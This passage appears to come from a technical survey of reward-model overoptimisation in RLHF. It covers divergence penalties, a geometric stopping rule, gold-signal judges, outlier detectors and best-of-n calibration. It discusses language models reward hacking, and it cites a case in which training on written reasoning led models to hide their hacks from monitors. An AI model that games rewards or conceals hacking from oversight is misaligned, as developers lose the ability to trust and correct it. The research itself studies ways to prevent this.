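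Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. The exact optimum of this objective can't be worse than the reference policy, because leaving the policy unchanged guarantees a change of zero. But it may be no better, and they show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

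### What changes under a chi-squared penalty

Under a chi-squared limit, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows linearly with its proxy reward, rather than exponentially as under a KL limit, and drops responses that score below some threshold. Until it drops any responses, gold reward rises by exactly ρ√χ² standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward, so gold reward cannot fall during this stage if ρ is positive.

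In the three-response example, linear reweighting raises gold reward to 0.64, while exponential reweighting peaks at 0.144. Gold reward falls only after the policy has dropped the worthless first response, because the policy then shifts from the good response to the exploit. With real rewards, this safe stage may be short. If the lowest-scoring response is four standard deviations below average, the policy starts dropping responses when gold reward has risen by only ρ/4 standard deviations.

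Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty scored 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. That difference is small compared with the variation between random seeds, although the chi-squared results varied less. They tried many penalty strengths and reported the best by gold reward, so the comparison doesn't test how well the theoretical value of λ works.

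When a policy takes many actions in sequence, it matters more whether the developer measures divergence in the action probabilities or in how often the policy reaches each combination of situation and action. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward favoured cheap treatment. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changed the probabilities of individual actions, but it eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising the first measure left the controller no better than the reference policy, while penalising the second improved it substantially, with either kind of divergence. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two measures are equivalent.

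Zhang and colleagues tested a related family, the Rényi divergences, which includes ln(1 + χ²). They made a proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed, whereas with the Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. But they used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the choice of divergence.

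A stronger restraint can also prevent gains that a good proxy would allow. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared ways of selecting among up to 1,024 responses to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Best-of-n and exponential reweighting typically improved accuracy and then reduced it. Linear reweighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The paper's own method chooses between exponential and linear reweighting for each prompt, based on how the highest proxy scores are distributed. It reached higher accuracy than linear reweighting and avoided the later decline. The distribution of the highest scores varied widely between prompts, so a single kind of limit is unlikely to suit them all.

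## What can be guaranteed from a bound on the proxy's error alone?

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a developer who cannot measure gold reward during a run can still stop before it falls, given a correct limit on how much the proxy disagrees with gold reward. Their rule halts the run when a step brings too little proxy reward for the distance it moves the policy. The rule is very cautious, though, and in their tests it lost between 10% and 44% of the gold reward on average.

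### Policies as points in a polytope

The limit is on an angle between the two rewards, which requires treating policies as points in space. When a policy takes many actions in sequence, its occupancy measure η records how often it takes each action a in each situation s:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(situation s and action a at time t).

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The policy's return, or expected total reward, is Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a), where R is the reward. When a language model answers one prompt with one response, η is the probability of each response, and the return is the average reward.

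If we use these numbers as coordinates, the possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. For one prompt, it is a triangle with three responses and a tetrahedron with four. The corners are policies that never randomise. Each face consists of policies that never take a particular action.

The return is a linear function of η, so it rises fastest in the same direction everywhere in the polytope. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the gold reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies identically. At 90°, moving in the proxy's direction leaves gold reward unchanged, and beyond 90° it lowers gold reward.

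For a single prompt, the angle is easy to compute. Subtract from each reward its plain average over all responses, and call the results r for the proxy and g for the gold reward. Then

cos θ = Σ r·g / (‖r‖ · ‖g‖),

where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of r. This is the ordinary correlation between the two rewards, except that every response counts equally, however unlikely the policy is to produce it.

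Suppose responses A, B, C and D have proxy rewards of 0, 2, 8 and 13 and gold rewards of 0, 2, 12 and 10. The proxy correctly scores A and B as poor, but wrongly scores D above C. After subtracting the averages, the proxy values are −5.75, −3.75, 2.25 and 7.25, with a norm ‖r‖ of 10.23. The gold values are −6, −4, 6 and 4, with a norm of 10.20. The dot product of the two vectors is 92, so cos θ is 0.88 and the angle θ between them is 28°.

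### Why gold reward can fall when the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues analyse steepest ascent, which always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. The ascent starts inside the polytope, from a policy that chooses at random, and at first moves straight along the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90°, gold reward must rise during this stretch.

Eventually the probability of some action reaches zero. The policy has then reached a face of the polytope and cannot move through it, so it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still increases the proxy reward most. Moving in this direction may lower the gold reward. The policy turns again as more actions reach zero probability.

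A turn never brings the path closer to the proxy's direction. If a later stretch gained proxy reward faster than the one before it, a straight line cutting the corner between them would also have gained faster than the earlier stretch, and steepest ascent would have taken that line. The proxy gain per unit of distance therefore never increases, and gold reward becomes more likely to fall as the run goes on.

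In the example, the policy first drops A and then B, which increases both rewards. After that, it can gain proxy reward only by replacing C with D, which the two rewards rank differently.

### The stopping rule

Let φ be the angle between a training step and the proxy's direction. The gold reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the step. If φ + θ is 90° or less, the step cannot lower gold reward. If it is more than 90°, the step would lower some reward whose direction is within θ of the proxy's, and the developer cannot rule out that this is the gold reward.

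The condition φ > 90° − θ is the same as cos φ < sin θ, and cos φ is the proxy gain divided by the distance moved and by ‖r‖. The developer should therefore halt before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · ‖r‖.

Only the proxy and the distance appear in this test. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between occupancy measures, not a KL divergence. (The pseudocode in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* has the inequality the wrong way round, and would halt before the first step. The theorem and its corollary have it right.)

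On the first stretch of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance is ‖r‖. The rule therefore halts the run once this rate falls below a fixed fraction of its starting value. The fraction is 17% for θ = 10°, 50% for 30° and 87% for 60°. The theorem fails above 90°, where even a step straight towards the proxy could lower gold reward, although the paper states it for angles up to 180°.

In the example, suppose the policy starts with a probability of 25% for each response, and the developer knows only that θ is at most 30°. The table shows steepest ascent for two possible gold rewards. One is the reward above, (0, 2, 12, 10), under which C is the best response. The other is (0, 2, 10, 12), under which D is the best response and the angle to the proxy is only 12°.

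| Stretch | Angle to proxy | Proxy gain per unit distance | Probabilities of A, B, C, D at the end | Proxy reward | Gold reward if C is best | Gold reward if D is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | – | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 5.75 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dropping A | 0° | 10.2 | 0%, 8.7%, 34.8%, 56.5% | 10.3 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Dropping B | 40° | 7.8 | 0%, 0%, 35.3%, 64.7% | 11.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
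| Dropping C | 70° | 3.5 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 13.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The threshold is sin 30° × 10.23, or 5.1, so the rule stops the run before the policy starts dropping C. A reward that lies 30° from the proxy, on the side away from the path, still rises along the stretch that drops B, because the angle between them is 40° + 30° = 70°. It would fall along the stretch that drops C, where the angle is 100°.

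The rule stops at the peak and saves 0.7 points if C is the best response, but it stops too early and loses 0.7 points if D is. Both gold rewards are within the error limit, so the developer cannot tell which case applies without measuring gold reward.

### In what sense the rule is optimal

The rule stops at the last point before the return under some reward within θ of the proxy could fall. Karwowski and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, if the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, the policy where the rule stops has the highest worst-case return of any policy along the path. A policy's worst-case return is its lowest return over all rewards of a given size within θ of the proxy.

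This is not quite true. In the example, among rewards with the same norm as the proxy, the worst-case gain since the start is 4.35 where the rule stops. Moving slightly further, until D has a probability of 67.5%, raises it to 4.38. Some rewards fall during this extra movement, but they had risen a lot earlier, so their total gain is not the smallest. The claim holds when the whole path lies in one plane, as it must with three responses. The difference here is tiny, and the guarantee that gold reward never falls does not depend on the claim.

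A developer could also maximise the worst case directly, over all policies and not only those on the path. For any policy, split its coordinates into a part along the proxy's direction and a part at right angles to it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the policy with the best worst case maximises

(part along the proxy) − tan θ · (part at right angles).

Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty discourages only movement perpendicular to the proxy. If θ is 0, there is no penalty. The worst case is the minimum of linear functions, so any local maximum is also the global one. In the example, this method gives C a probability of 32.5% and D 67.5%, very close to the stopping rule's result.

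The paper also gives a limit on regret, the gap between the best possible gold reward and the gold reward at the stop. If both rewards have a norm of 1,

regret ≤ (width of the polytope) − (distance moved) · cos θ,

where the width is the largest distance between any two policies. In the example, this allows a regret of up to 9.6 points. The true regret is 1.3 points if C is best, and even staying at the random policy would cost only 6, so the limit is no help here.

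The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that all the movement is along the proxy's direction, which is true only up to the first turn. If the overall movement makes an angle α with the proxy, replacing cos θ with cos(α + θ) repairs the argument. The limit in the example then rises to 10.1 points.

### How much reward the rule gives up

Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations to see how often true reward falls during proxy optimisation. They used small artificial environments, including grids with up to 14 squares on a side, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and environments with random transitions. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, using two methods that gradually make a random policy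 more decisive.

True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting cases. This was common in these environments, but less frequent than the "high probability" claimed in the paper's introduction. Proxies at a larger angle led to larger falls and earlier peaks. However, the angle accounted for only about 12% of the variation in where the peak occurred, so even an exact value of θ would predict the peak poorly.

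True reward never fell with the stopping rule, as the theorem predicts. The researchers had created both the true and proxy rewards, so they could give the rule the correct angle. The table shows the true reward lost by using the rule with one of the two optimisation methods; the other method gave similar results.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
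| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Results varied widely around the averages. With random transitions, the rule lost almost no reward in half the cases, but every environment had cases where it lost nearly all the reward. In other cases, it gained reward by avoiding a fall.

Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a line to the cases in which true reward would have fallen without the rule. According to this line, stopping early beat training to the end only when the fall was larger than about 21% of the gap between the worst and best possible policies. The fit is loose, but it suggests that stopping early often loses more true reward than it saves. They recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a fall is essential, and hope someone will find a principled way to relax it.

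### Where the limit on the angle would come from

The guarantee holds only if θ is within the limit the developer sets. Setting the limit too high is still safe, but it stops the run earlier than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the limit is too low, the result may be as bad as training with no stopping rule.

They suggest estimating θ from the proxy's training method and amount of data, or from expert judgements of true reward. Training error is not a safe guide. Low training error "does not guarantee low regret", as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) puts it. A reward model can fit its training comparisons well and still be wrong about responses they did not include.

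In the online discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth raised a more basic objection, that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". If a proxy were within ε of the true reward everywhere, optimising it fully would lose at most 2ε of true reward, because the proxy could underrate the best policy by ε and overrate the chosen one by ε. In the well-known failures, the proxy is not even roughly right once behaviour changes. When the British authorities paid a bounty for dead snakes, people started farming snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer showed whether the authorities were getting rid of them. Wentworth is concerned that a limit on the angle rules out this kind of breakdown by assumption.

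One of the paper's authors replied that the angle counts all situations and actions equally, not just those that occur in practice. Two rewards that agree about ordinary behaviour but disagree about snake farms can therefore be far apart. The author accepted that many cases of Goodhart's law are like this, and that the quantities involved are hard to approximate. The results would then be mainly useful in training schemes that keep estimating the distance between the rewards.

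The three-response example from the section on KL budgets shows both sides of this exchange. The proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 2, the gold rewards were 0, 1 and −1, and the third response was a rare exploit. Over the reference policy's own responses, the correlation between the rewards is 0.58, which looks reasonably good. When all three responses count equally, the angle between the rewards is 120°, so the angle detects the exploit, as the author says. But a developer who knew the angle could not train at all, and one who estimated it from ordinary responses would greatly underestimate it.

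### Whether the rule would let a language model train

Another reader guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. If an agent is trained to play a Mario game by rewarding it for moving right, it at first becomes more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise too. That reward falls once the agent learns to jump over the pit. To keep every reward that rises at first from falling later, training would have to stop before the agent clears the first obstacle. A third participant replied that a limit on the angle excludes rewards as perverse as this one. That is right if the limit is tight, but they were not convinced by any existing idea for obtaining one.

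For language models, a calculation supports the pessimistic guess. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, the reference policy divides its probability equally among 100 of them, and proxy rewards vary as much among those 100 as among the full million. If a training step moves probability only among the 100, the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy is at most about √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01. The angle is therefore at least 89.4°, and the rule would allow the step only if θ were below 0.6°.

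A real language model has far more possible responses than the simulations did, and most of them are nonsense. When all responses count equally, the nonsense ones dominate the proxy's direction. The simulations avoided this problem by starting from a random policy in a small environment.

Computation is a further obstacle. Even in the simulations, exact steepest ascent was infeasible because the number of corners of the polytope grows exponentially with the number of situations, so Karwowski and colleagues approximated it with the two optimisation methods. In larger environments, one could estimate occupancy measures by running the policy many times, but they warn that this may require a lot of computation and be noisy.

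One commenter, who had studied occupancy measures for a PhD, also doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. This objection weakens the guarantee less than it weakens the explanation of why gold reward falls, because the theorem compares any two policies. A developer could therefore apply the test to each step of any algorithm, given the right angle and accurate distances.

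### Less pessimistic versions

One way to relax the rule is to weight each response by how often the reference policy produces it. The cosine of the angle then becomes the correlation ρ between the proxy and gold rewards under the reference policy, and the distance from the reference policy becomes √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Under this weighting, gold reward cannot be below its starting level as long as the proxy gain, in standard deviations, is at least √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². The guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues in the previous section reaches zero at exactly this threshold, so the theorem and their guarantee are the same geometric result with different weights.

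The choice of weights matters a great deal. In the three-response example, the weighted angle is 54° instead of 120°. With these weights, the stopping rule halts training by exponential reweighting at an exponent of about 1.2, where gold reward peaks. As with the chi-squared guarantee, the match is this close only because there are three responses. With more responses, the rule would again have to guard against many rewards other than the true one.

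Laidlaw and colleagues use a technique from earlier work on imitation learning to avoid computing occupancy measures exactly, which would require listing every situation. They train a second network, called a discriminator, to predict whether a situation and action came from the current policy or the reference policy. Its output estimates the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

They used this in a traffic simulator where a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. Under normal driving the two rise and fall together. When they optimised the proxy without restraint, the automated cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so it is the kind of breakdown Wentworth described.

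The true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. With the best penalty on the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, it rose to −1,150, not far below the −930 from training on the true reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the discriminator to maximise the worst case directly. Its method repeatedly estimates the occupancy ratio, finds the worst reward for the current policy among those sufficiently correlated with the proxy, and updates the policy to do better on that reward. The paper proves that training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the objective, with an error that depends on how well the discriminator estimates the ratio. This is weaker than the result for the exact version, where any such point is the best possible. Like the chi-squared penalty, the method changes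 what the policy optimises rather than deciding when to stop.

Karwowski and colleagues outline a different remedy, which uses their rule to decide when the developer needs more information about the true reward. Training continues until the next step could lower some reward within θ of the proxy. The developer then obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller limit on its angle, and training resumes. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the limit shrinks towards zero as the developer asks for more information. In the four-response example, the developer could drop A and B without new information and would need a better proxy only to choose between C and D. The proof assumes a source that always supplies a better proxy and a correct limit on its angle, which in practice would require measuring gold reward.

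## What can serve as a gold signal, and how does it locate the stopping point?

A gold signal can locate the peak only if it starts to fall when gold reward does. It can be wrong in other ways. If a judge scores every checkpoint 10 points too high, its scores still peak at the right step. But if a judge is nearly perfect at the start and its errors grow as the policy changes, it can miss the peak.

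For a gold signal, developers can use human judgments, a larger reward model or language-model judge, the policy's performance on held-out tasks, or warning signs in a model's written reasoning or internal representations.

| Signal | Cost | Main source of noise | What it may share with the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgements | High | Small samples and disagreement between raters | Raters' habits, if similar raters labelled the proxy's training data |
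| Larger reward model or judge | Moderate | Little, once averaged over many responses | Training data, base model or grading instructions |
| Held-out tasks | Low, if a program can mark the answers | Number of tasks | Usually little, but the tasks cover only some abilities |
| Warning signs inside a model | Very low | False alarms from harmless changes | Depends on the model that produces the sign |

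Human judgements are usually closest to what the developer wants, but they are expensive, which limits the sample size and makes noise a problem. A win rate near 50% from 400 comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and halving that takes 1,600 comparisons. Human judgements can also share the proxy's biases. If raters favour long answers and a reward model learns this from them, both will keep rewarding length.

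A language-model judge can compare thousands of responses at each checkpoint. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used GPT-4 in this way to track the training of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, because a judge may favour the first response. When the proxy was a standard reward model, the policy's win rate against its starting point fell markedly late in training.

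Held-out tasks with definite answers avoid some of a judge's biases, because extra length or confident wording does not make a wrong answer correct. But the choice of tasks affects where the peak appears. The 120-billion-parameter model in *Critical-State RL* peaked at step 35 on validation tasks and at step 15 on a public benchmark. In the small-policy experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, gold reward levelled off, and only a separate test on factual questions showed that the policies had stopped answering them.

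### Why a judge that shares the proxy's errors misses the peak

Let the proxy reward P be the gold reward G plus an error E. Suppose a judge J makes a fraction c of the same error. Then

J = G + c·E = (1 − c)·G + c·P.

Past its peak, gold reward (G) falls while proxy reward (P) still rises. The judge's score therefore keeps rising until G is falling c/(1 − c) times as fast as P is rising, which is equally fast if c is 0.5 and four times as fast if c is 0.8.

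In the simulated run in *Critical-State RL*, the proxy reward was 1 − e^−θ, where θ is the amount of training, and the gold reward was 0.15θ lower. The judge's score then peaks at θ = −ln(0.15 × (1 − c)).

| Fraction of the proxy's error in the judge | Judge's score peaks at θ = | Gold reward there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 2.59 | 0.536 |
| 0.8 | 3.51 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 4.20 | 0.355 |
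| 1 | never | – |

Using the judge more often and averaging its scores removes random noise but not the shared error, which is the same every time. Adding a second judge helps only if its errors are different, so two judges trained on the same comparisons may agree even when both are wrong.

Checking whether the judge overrates a later checkpoint takes far fewer human judgements than measuring the whole gold curve. Suppose the judge picks the step-400 checkpoint over the step-200 checkpoint in 60% of comparisons, but people pick it in only 45% of 400 comparisons. The 15-point gap is six times the standard error of the human result, so the judge is almost certainly overrating the later checkpoint.

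Much of the research on overoptimisation avoids this problem by treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward. A developer who uses such a model to judge a real run will find where that model's scores peak, which may not be where human ratings would peak.

### Outliers in a reward model's representations

A warning sign may take little enough compute to check at every step, though it does not measure quality. Miao and colleagues developed one from a reward model called InfoRM. Before scoring a response, InfoRM compresses it into a list of 128 or 256 numbers. Its training penalises information in the list that does not help predict people's preferences.

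The detector compares responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy. It first finds the average list μ for the reference responses, and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For each new response, with list s, it then calculates

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The distance d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation in any direction relative to the usual spread in that direction. If reference responses have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as half a standard deviation in the first and ten in the second. In a test on one model and dataset, this distance clearly separated reward-hacked responses from normal ones, while two simpler distances did not.

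If the reference lists follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution. For lists of 128 numbers, d² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 only 1% of the time. The detector counts a response as an outlier if its d² is above this 1% threshold, and reports the percentage of outliers. About 1% of responses should be outliers at the start of training, and a much larger share indicates that the policy's responses have become unlike the reference responses.

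Miao and colleagues checked this on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. One such response, to a question about weird Christmas traditions, kept repeating good wishes for the holiday season. The hacked responses were consistently outliers. During training with a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply.

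They then used the detector to stop training early, and tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Early stopping gave a substantially higher win rate than training to the end on the same standard reward model. It also beat training with a KL penalty, even though they had tuned the penalty's strength by hand. A developer using this method must still decide what share of outliers is too high.

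The detector has some of the same weaknesses as a KL budget. It flags unusual responses, so it may also flag a useful new way of answering that the policy has learned, and it might miss a persuasive but false answer. GPT-4's three criteria do not include falsehood, so the tests would not have revealed such misses. InfoRM learned from the same human comparisons as the standard reward model, so it may share errors that come from the raters. The method does not work with every reward model, because outliers in the standard model's representations did not reliably indicate hacking.

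### Why a signal stops being evidence once training acts on it

If training rewards or penalises a warning sign, the policy can learn to change the sign without changing the behaviour behind it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small Google run that also trained on the model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. A developer who stopped training only when such terms became common would have let this run continue.

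The outlier detector can fail in the same way. Miao and colleagues also added the Mahalanobis distance to the training objective as a penalty. The share of outliers then stayed low, which they took as further confirmation that the penalty prevents reward hacking. On its own this is weak evidence, because penalising the distance should reduce outliers whether or not the responses improve.

GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they were not part of the reward. On prompts that test harmlessness, Llama 2 trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against the same model trained with InfoRM alone, and lost 16.3%. Its advantage was much smaller on prompts that test helpfulness, where it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

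Using a signal only to decide when to stop puts less optimisation pressure on it than using it as a penalty, because choosing the best of 30 checkpoints is a single selection, while a penalty affects every update. But the pressure adds up if the developer keeps using the same signal. Someone who tries 50 reward designs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest has partly selected for the judge's errors. One measure, perhaps a set of human comparisons, is therefore worth keeping out of all these decisions until the end.

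### Calibrating best-of-n once

With best-of-n, a developer can find the stopping point from a single batch of responses with gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues propose doing this once and reusing the resulting n. They suggest getting the gold scores from a language-model judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive for regular use.

Let u be a response's proxy percentile, the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that have a lower proxy reward. The probability that all n draws fall below percentile u is uⁿ, so the percentile of the chosen response has density n·u^(n−1). If g(u) is the average gold reward of responses at percentile u, then

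expected gold = ∫ g(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The curve g does not depend on n, so once the developer has estimated it, this formula predicts the gold reward for every n.

Suppose g(u) = 2u − 1.5u⁴. This curve rises until about the 69th percentile, where gold reward is 1.04, and then falls to 0.5 at u = 1. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so expected gold reward is 2n/(n + 1) − 1.5n/(n + 4).

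| n | Average proxy percentile | Expected gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.833 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.857 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.85 |
| 14 | 93% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.54 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.50 |

The developer should stop at three draws. By fourteen draws, all the improvement over a single response is gone.

### The single-turning-point theorem

The peak would be easy to find if expected gold reward always rose, always fell, or had exactly one turning point as optimisation strength increased. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem guarantees this for any family of policies with a strength setting, such as n, under three conditions. First, for any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger policy's density to the weaker one's must strictly increase with u. Second, the score (the rate at which log density changes with strength) must be continuous and strictly increasing in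 u. Third, gold reward must be bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. The density ratio for two values n₁ < n₂ is (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), and the score is 1/n + ln u. Both increase with u. According to the paper, the slopes of g at its two ends then determine how expected gold reward changes with n. If g rises at the bottom and falls at the top, expected gold reward rises and then falls. If g rises at both ends, more draws should always increase it.

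The theorem is false for arbitrary gold rewards, as the earlier example with two separate bands of good responses showed. It also fails for some smooth curves, such as g(u) = u − u⁴ + 0.3u²⁰, which rises at both ends. Expected gold reward for this curve rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.36 at n = 2, falls to 0.27 at n = 30, and then climbs back towards 0.30 as n grows. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function of u to the product of g and the score, and that product changes with n.

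The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if g itself rises and then falls. Such a g crosses any fixed level at most twice, first going up and then coming down. A classical result on densities such as n·u^(n−1) implies that expected gold reward also crosses that level at most twice, in the same order. Expected gold reward therefore can't have two peaks, because a curve with two peaks would cross some level more than twice.

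### Solving for the peak with HedgeTune

At the peak, a small increase in n does not change expected gold reward. For best-of-n, this first-order condition is

∫ g(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n·ln u is positive when u is above e^(−1/n), which is about the 72nd percentile for n = 3. Increasing n therefore moves probability from responses below that percentile to responses above it. At the peak, the gold reward gained above this point equals the gold reward lost below it. In the worked example, this condition becomes 2/(n + 1)² = 6/(n + 4)², which gives n = 3.10, or 3 after rounding.

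Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation numerically. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and replaces the integral with a sum over the responses. It then searches for the n at which the sum is zero and rounds it to the nearest whole number. It does not need the language model's probabilities.

The equation also holds at a trough in gold reward, so a search can return the worst n instead of the best. With g(u) = u − u⁴ + 0.3u²⁰, a search that starts between n = 10 and n = 100 ends near n = 31, where gold reward is lowest for any n above 1. Plotting the predicted gold reward for every n of interest takes little compute and avoids this mistake.

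The estimate also depends on a few responses at the top of the proxy's ranking. For large n, best-of-n returns a response from the top 1/n of the ranking about 63% of the time. If the developer has gold scores for 1,000 responses, only ten are in the top 1%, and those ten largely determine the prediction for n = 100. Proxy scores are easy to get, so the developer could score many more responses with the proxy and get gold scores mainly for the ones near the top.

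Khalaf and colleagues extend the method to two variants of best-of-n. One of them, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and chooses one at random, favouring those with high proxy scores. A parameter λ controls how strongly it favours them, from a uniformly random choice at λ = 0 to ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. At the best λ, the covariance between gold reward and proxy percentile within a set of n draws, averaged over many sets, is zero. The paper's main text instead gives the covariance over all chosen responses, which is a different quantity, but the derivation in its appendix supports the average within sets. The single-turning-point theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, as the paper acknowledges, so the search for λ is less reliable.

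Best-of-Poisson instead makes the number of draws random, equal to one plus a Poisson random variable with mean μ. When proxy rewards are uniform, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average proxy reward. But in the worked example, its highest expected gold reward is 0.83, with about 3.9 draws on average, which is lower than the 0.857 that ordinary best-of-n reaches with exactly three.

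### How well calibration worked in experiments

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a formula that makes gold reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u). It found the exact peak, at 12 or 13 draws.

In a second test, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the gold reward. The proxy matched the gold reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, where the researchers reversed it so that better summaries got lower scores. They measured how often the chosen summary's gold reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%. Under best-of-n, this rate rose and then fell as n increased. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

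The third test used errors that arose naturally. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, labelled by a larger reward model that served as the gold reward. For some proxies, they flipped a quarter of the labels. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

Reward hacking was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less training data. Where gold reward rose and then fell, best-of-n with a suitable n reached the peak, and soft best-of-n reached the same peak and then stayed almost level as n increased. Some proxies lowered gold reward from the second draw onwards, so the best choice was n = 1. With others, gold reward fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, so a developer who tested only small values would have given up on them too soon.

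These experiments show that a good setting usually exists, but they are weaker evidence that a developer could find it. The researchers used the same responses to choose each setting and to measure its benefit, and they had a gold score for every response. A developer with only a few hundred gold scores would estimate the peak less accurately.

Calibration also does not extend easily to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only selects from the reference policy's responses, so a batch of those responses can show what any moderate n would do. Predicting the gold reward of a policy at K nats this way takes roughly e^K reference responses. At 20 nats, where gold reward peaked in the earlier reinforcement learning example, that is almost 500 million. The trained policy may also learn new kinds of response whose gold reward differs from that of reference responses at the same proxy percentile. The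 developer therefore has to sample from the checkpoints and measure gold reward repeatedly during the run, which makes noise a larger problem.

### Holding the proxy at a threshold instead of halting

A developer can also find the proxy score at which gold reward peaks and keep training from exceeding it. This threshold may transfer between optimisers better than a KL budget, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward than against KL divergence.

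*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for rewards that combine several proxies. Each proxy has its own threshold, beyond which higher scores go with worse evaluations. The method keeps each proxy within its useful range while training continues, because stopping the whole run when one proxy reaches its threshold would give up any improvement still available from the others.

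It does this with Lagrange multipliers, which act as adjustable weights on the proxies. In a simple version, a proxy's weight rises while its average score is below the threshold and falls while the score is above it. If the score stays too high, the weight becomes negative, and training pushes the score back down.

The thresholds depend on one another. If two proxies both favour long answers, optimising one also raises the other, so a threshold found by optimising one proxy alone may be wrong when both are in use. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between proxies significantly affected where the thresholds lay, so they also developed a version of their method that uses evaluation scores to search for the thresholds during a single run. Keeping the proxies within their thresholds improved evaluation performance, but any errors that the evaluation scores share with the proxies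 will shift the thresholds.

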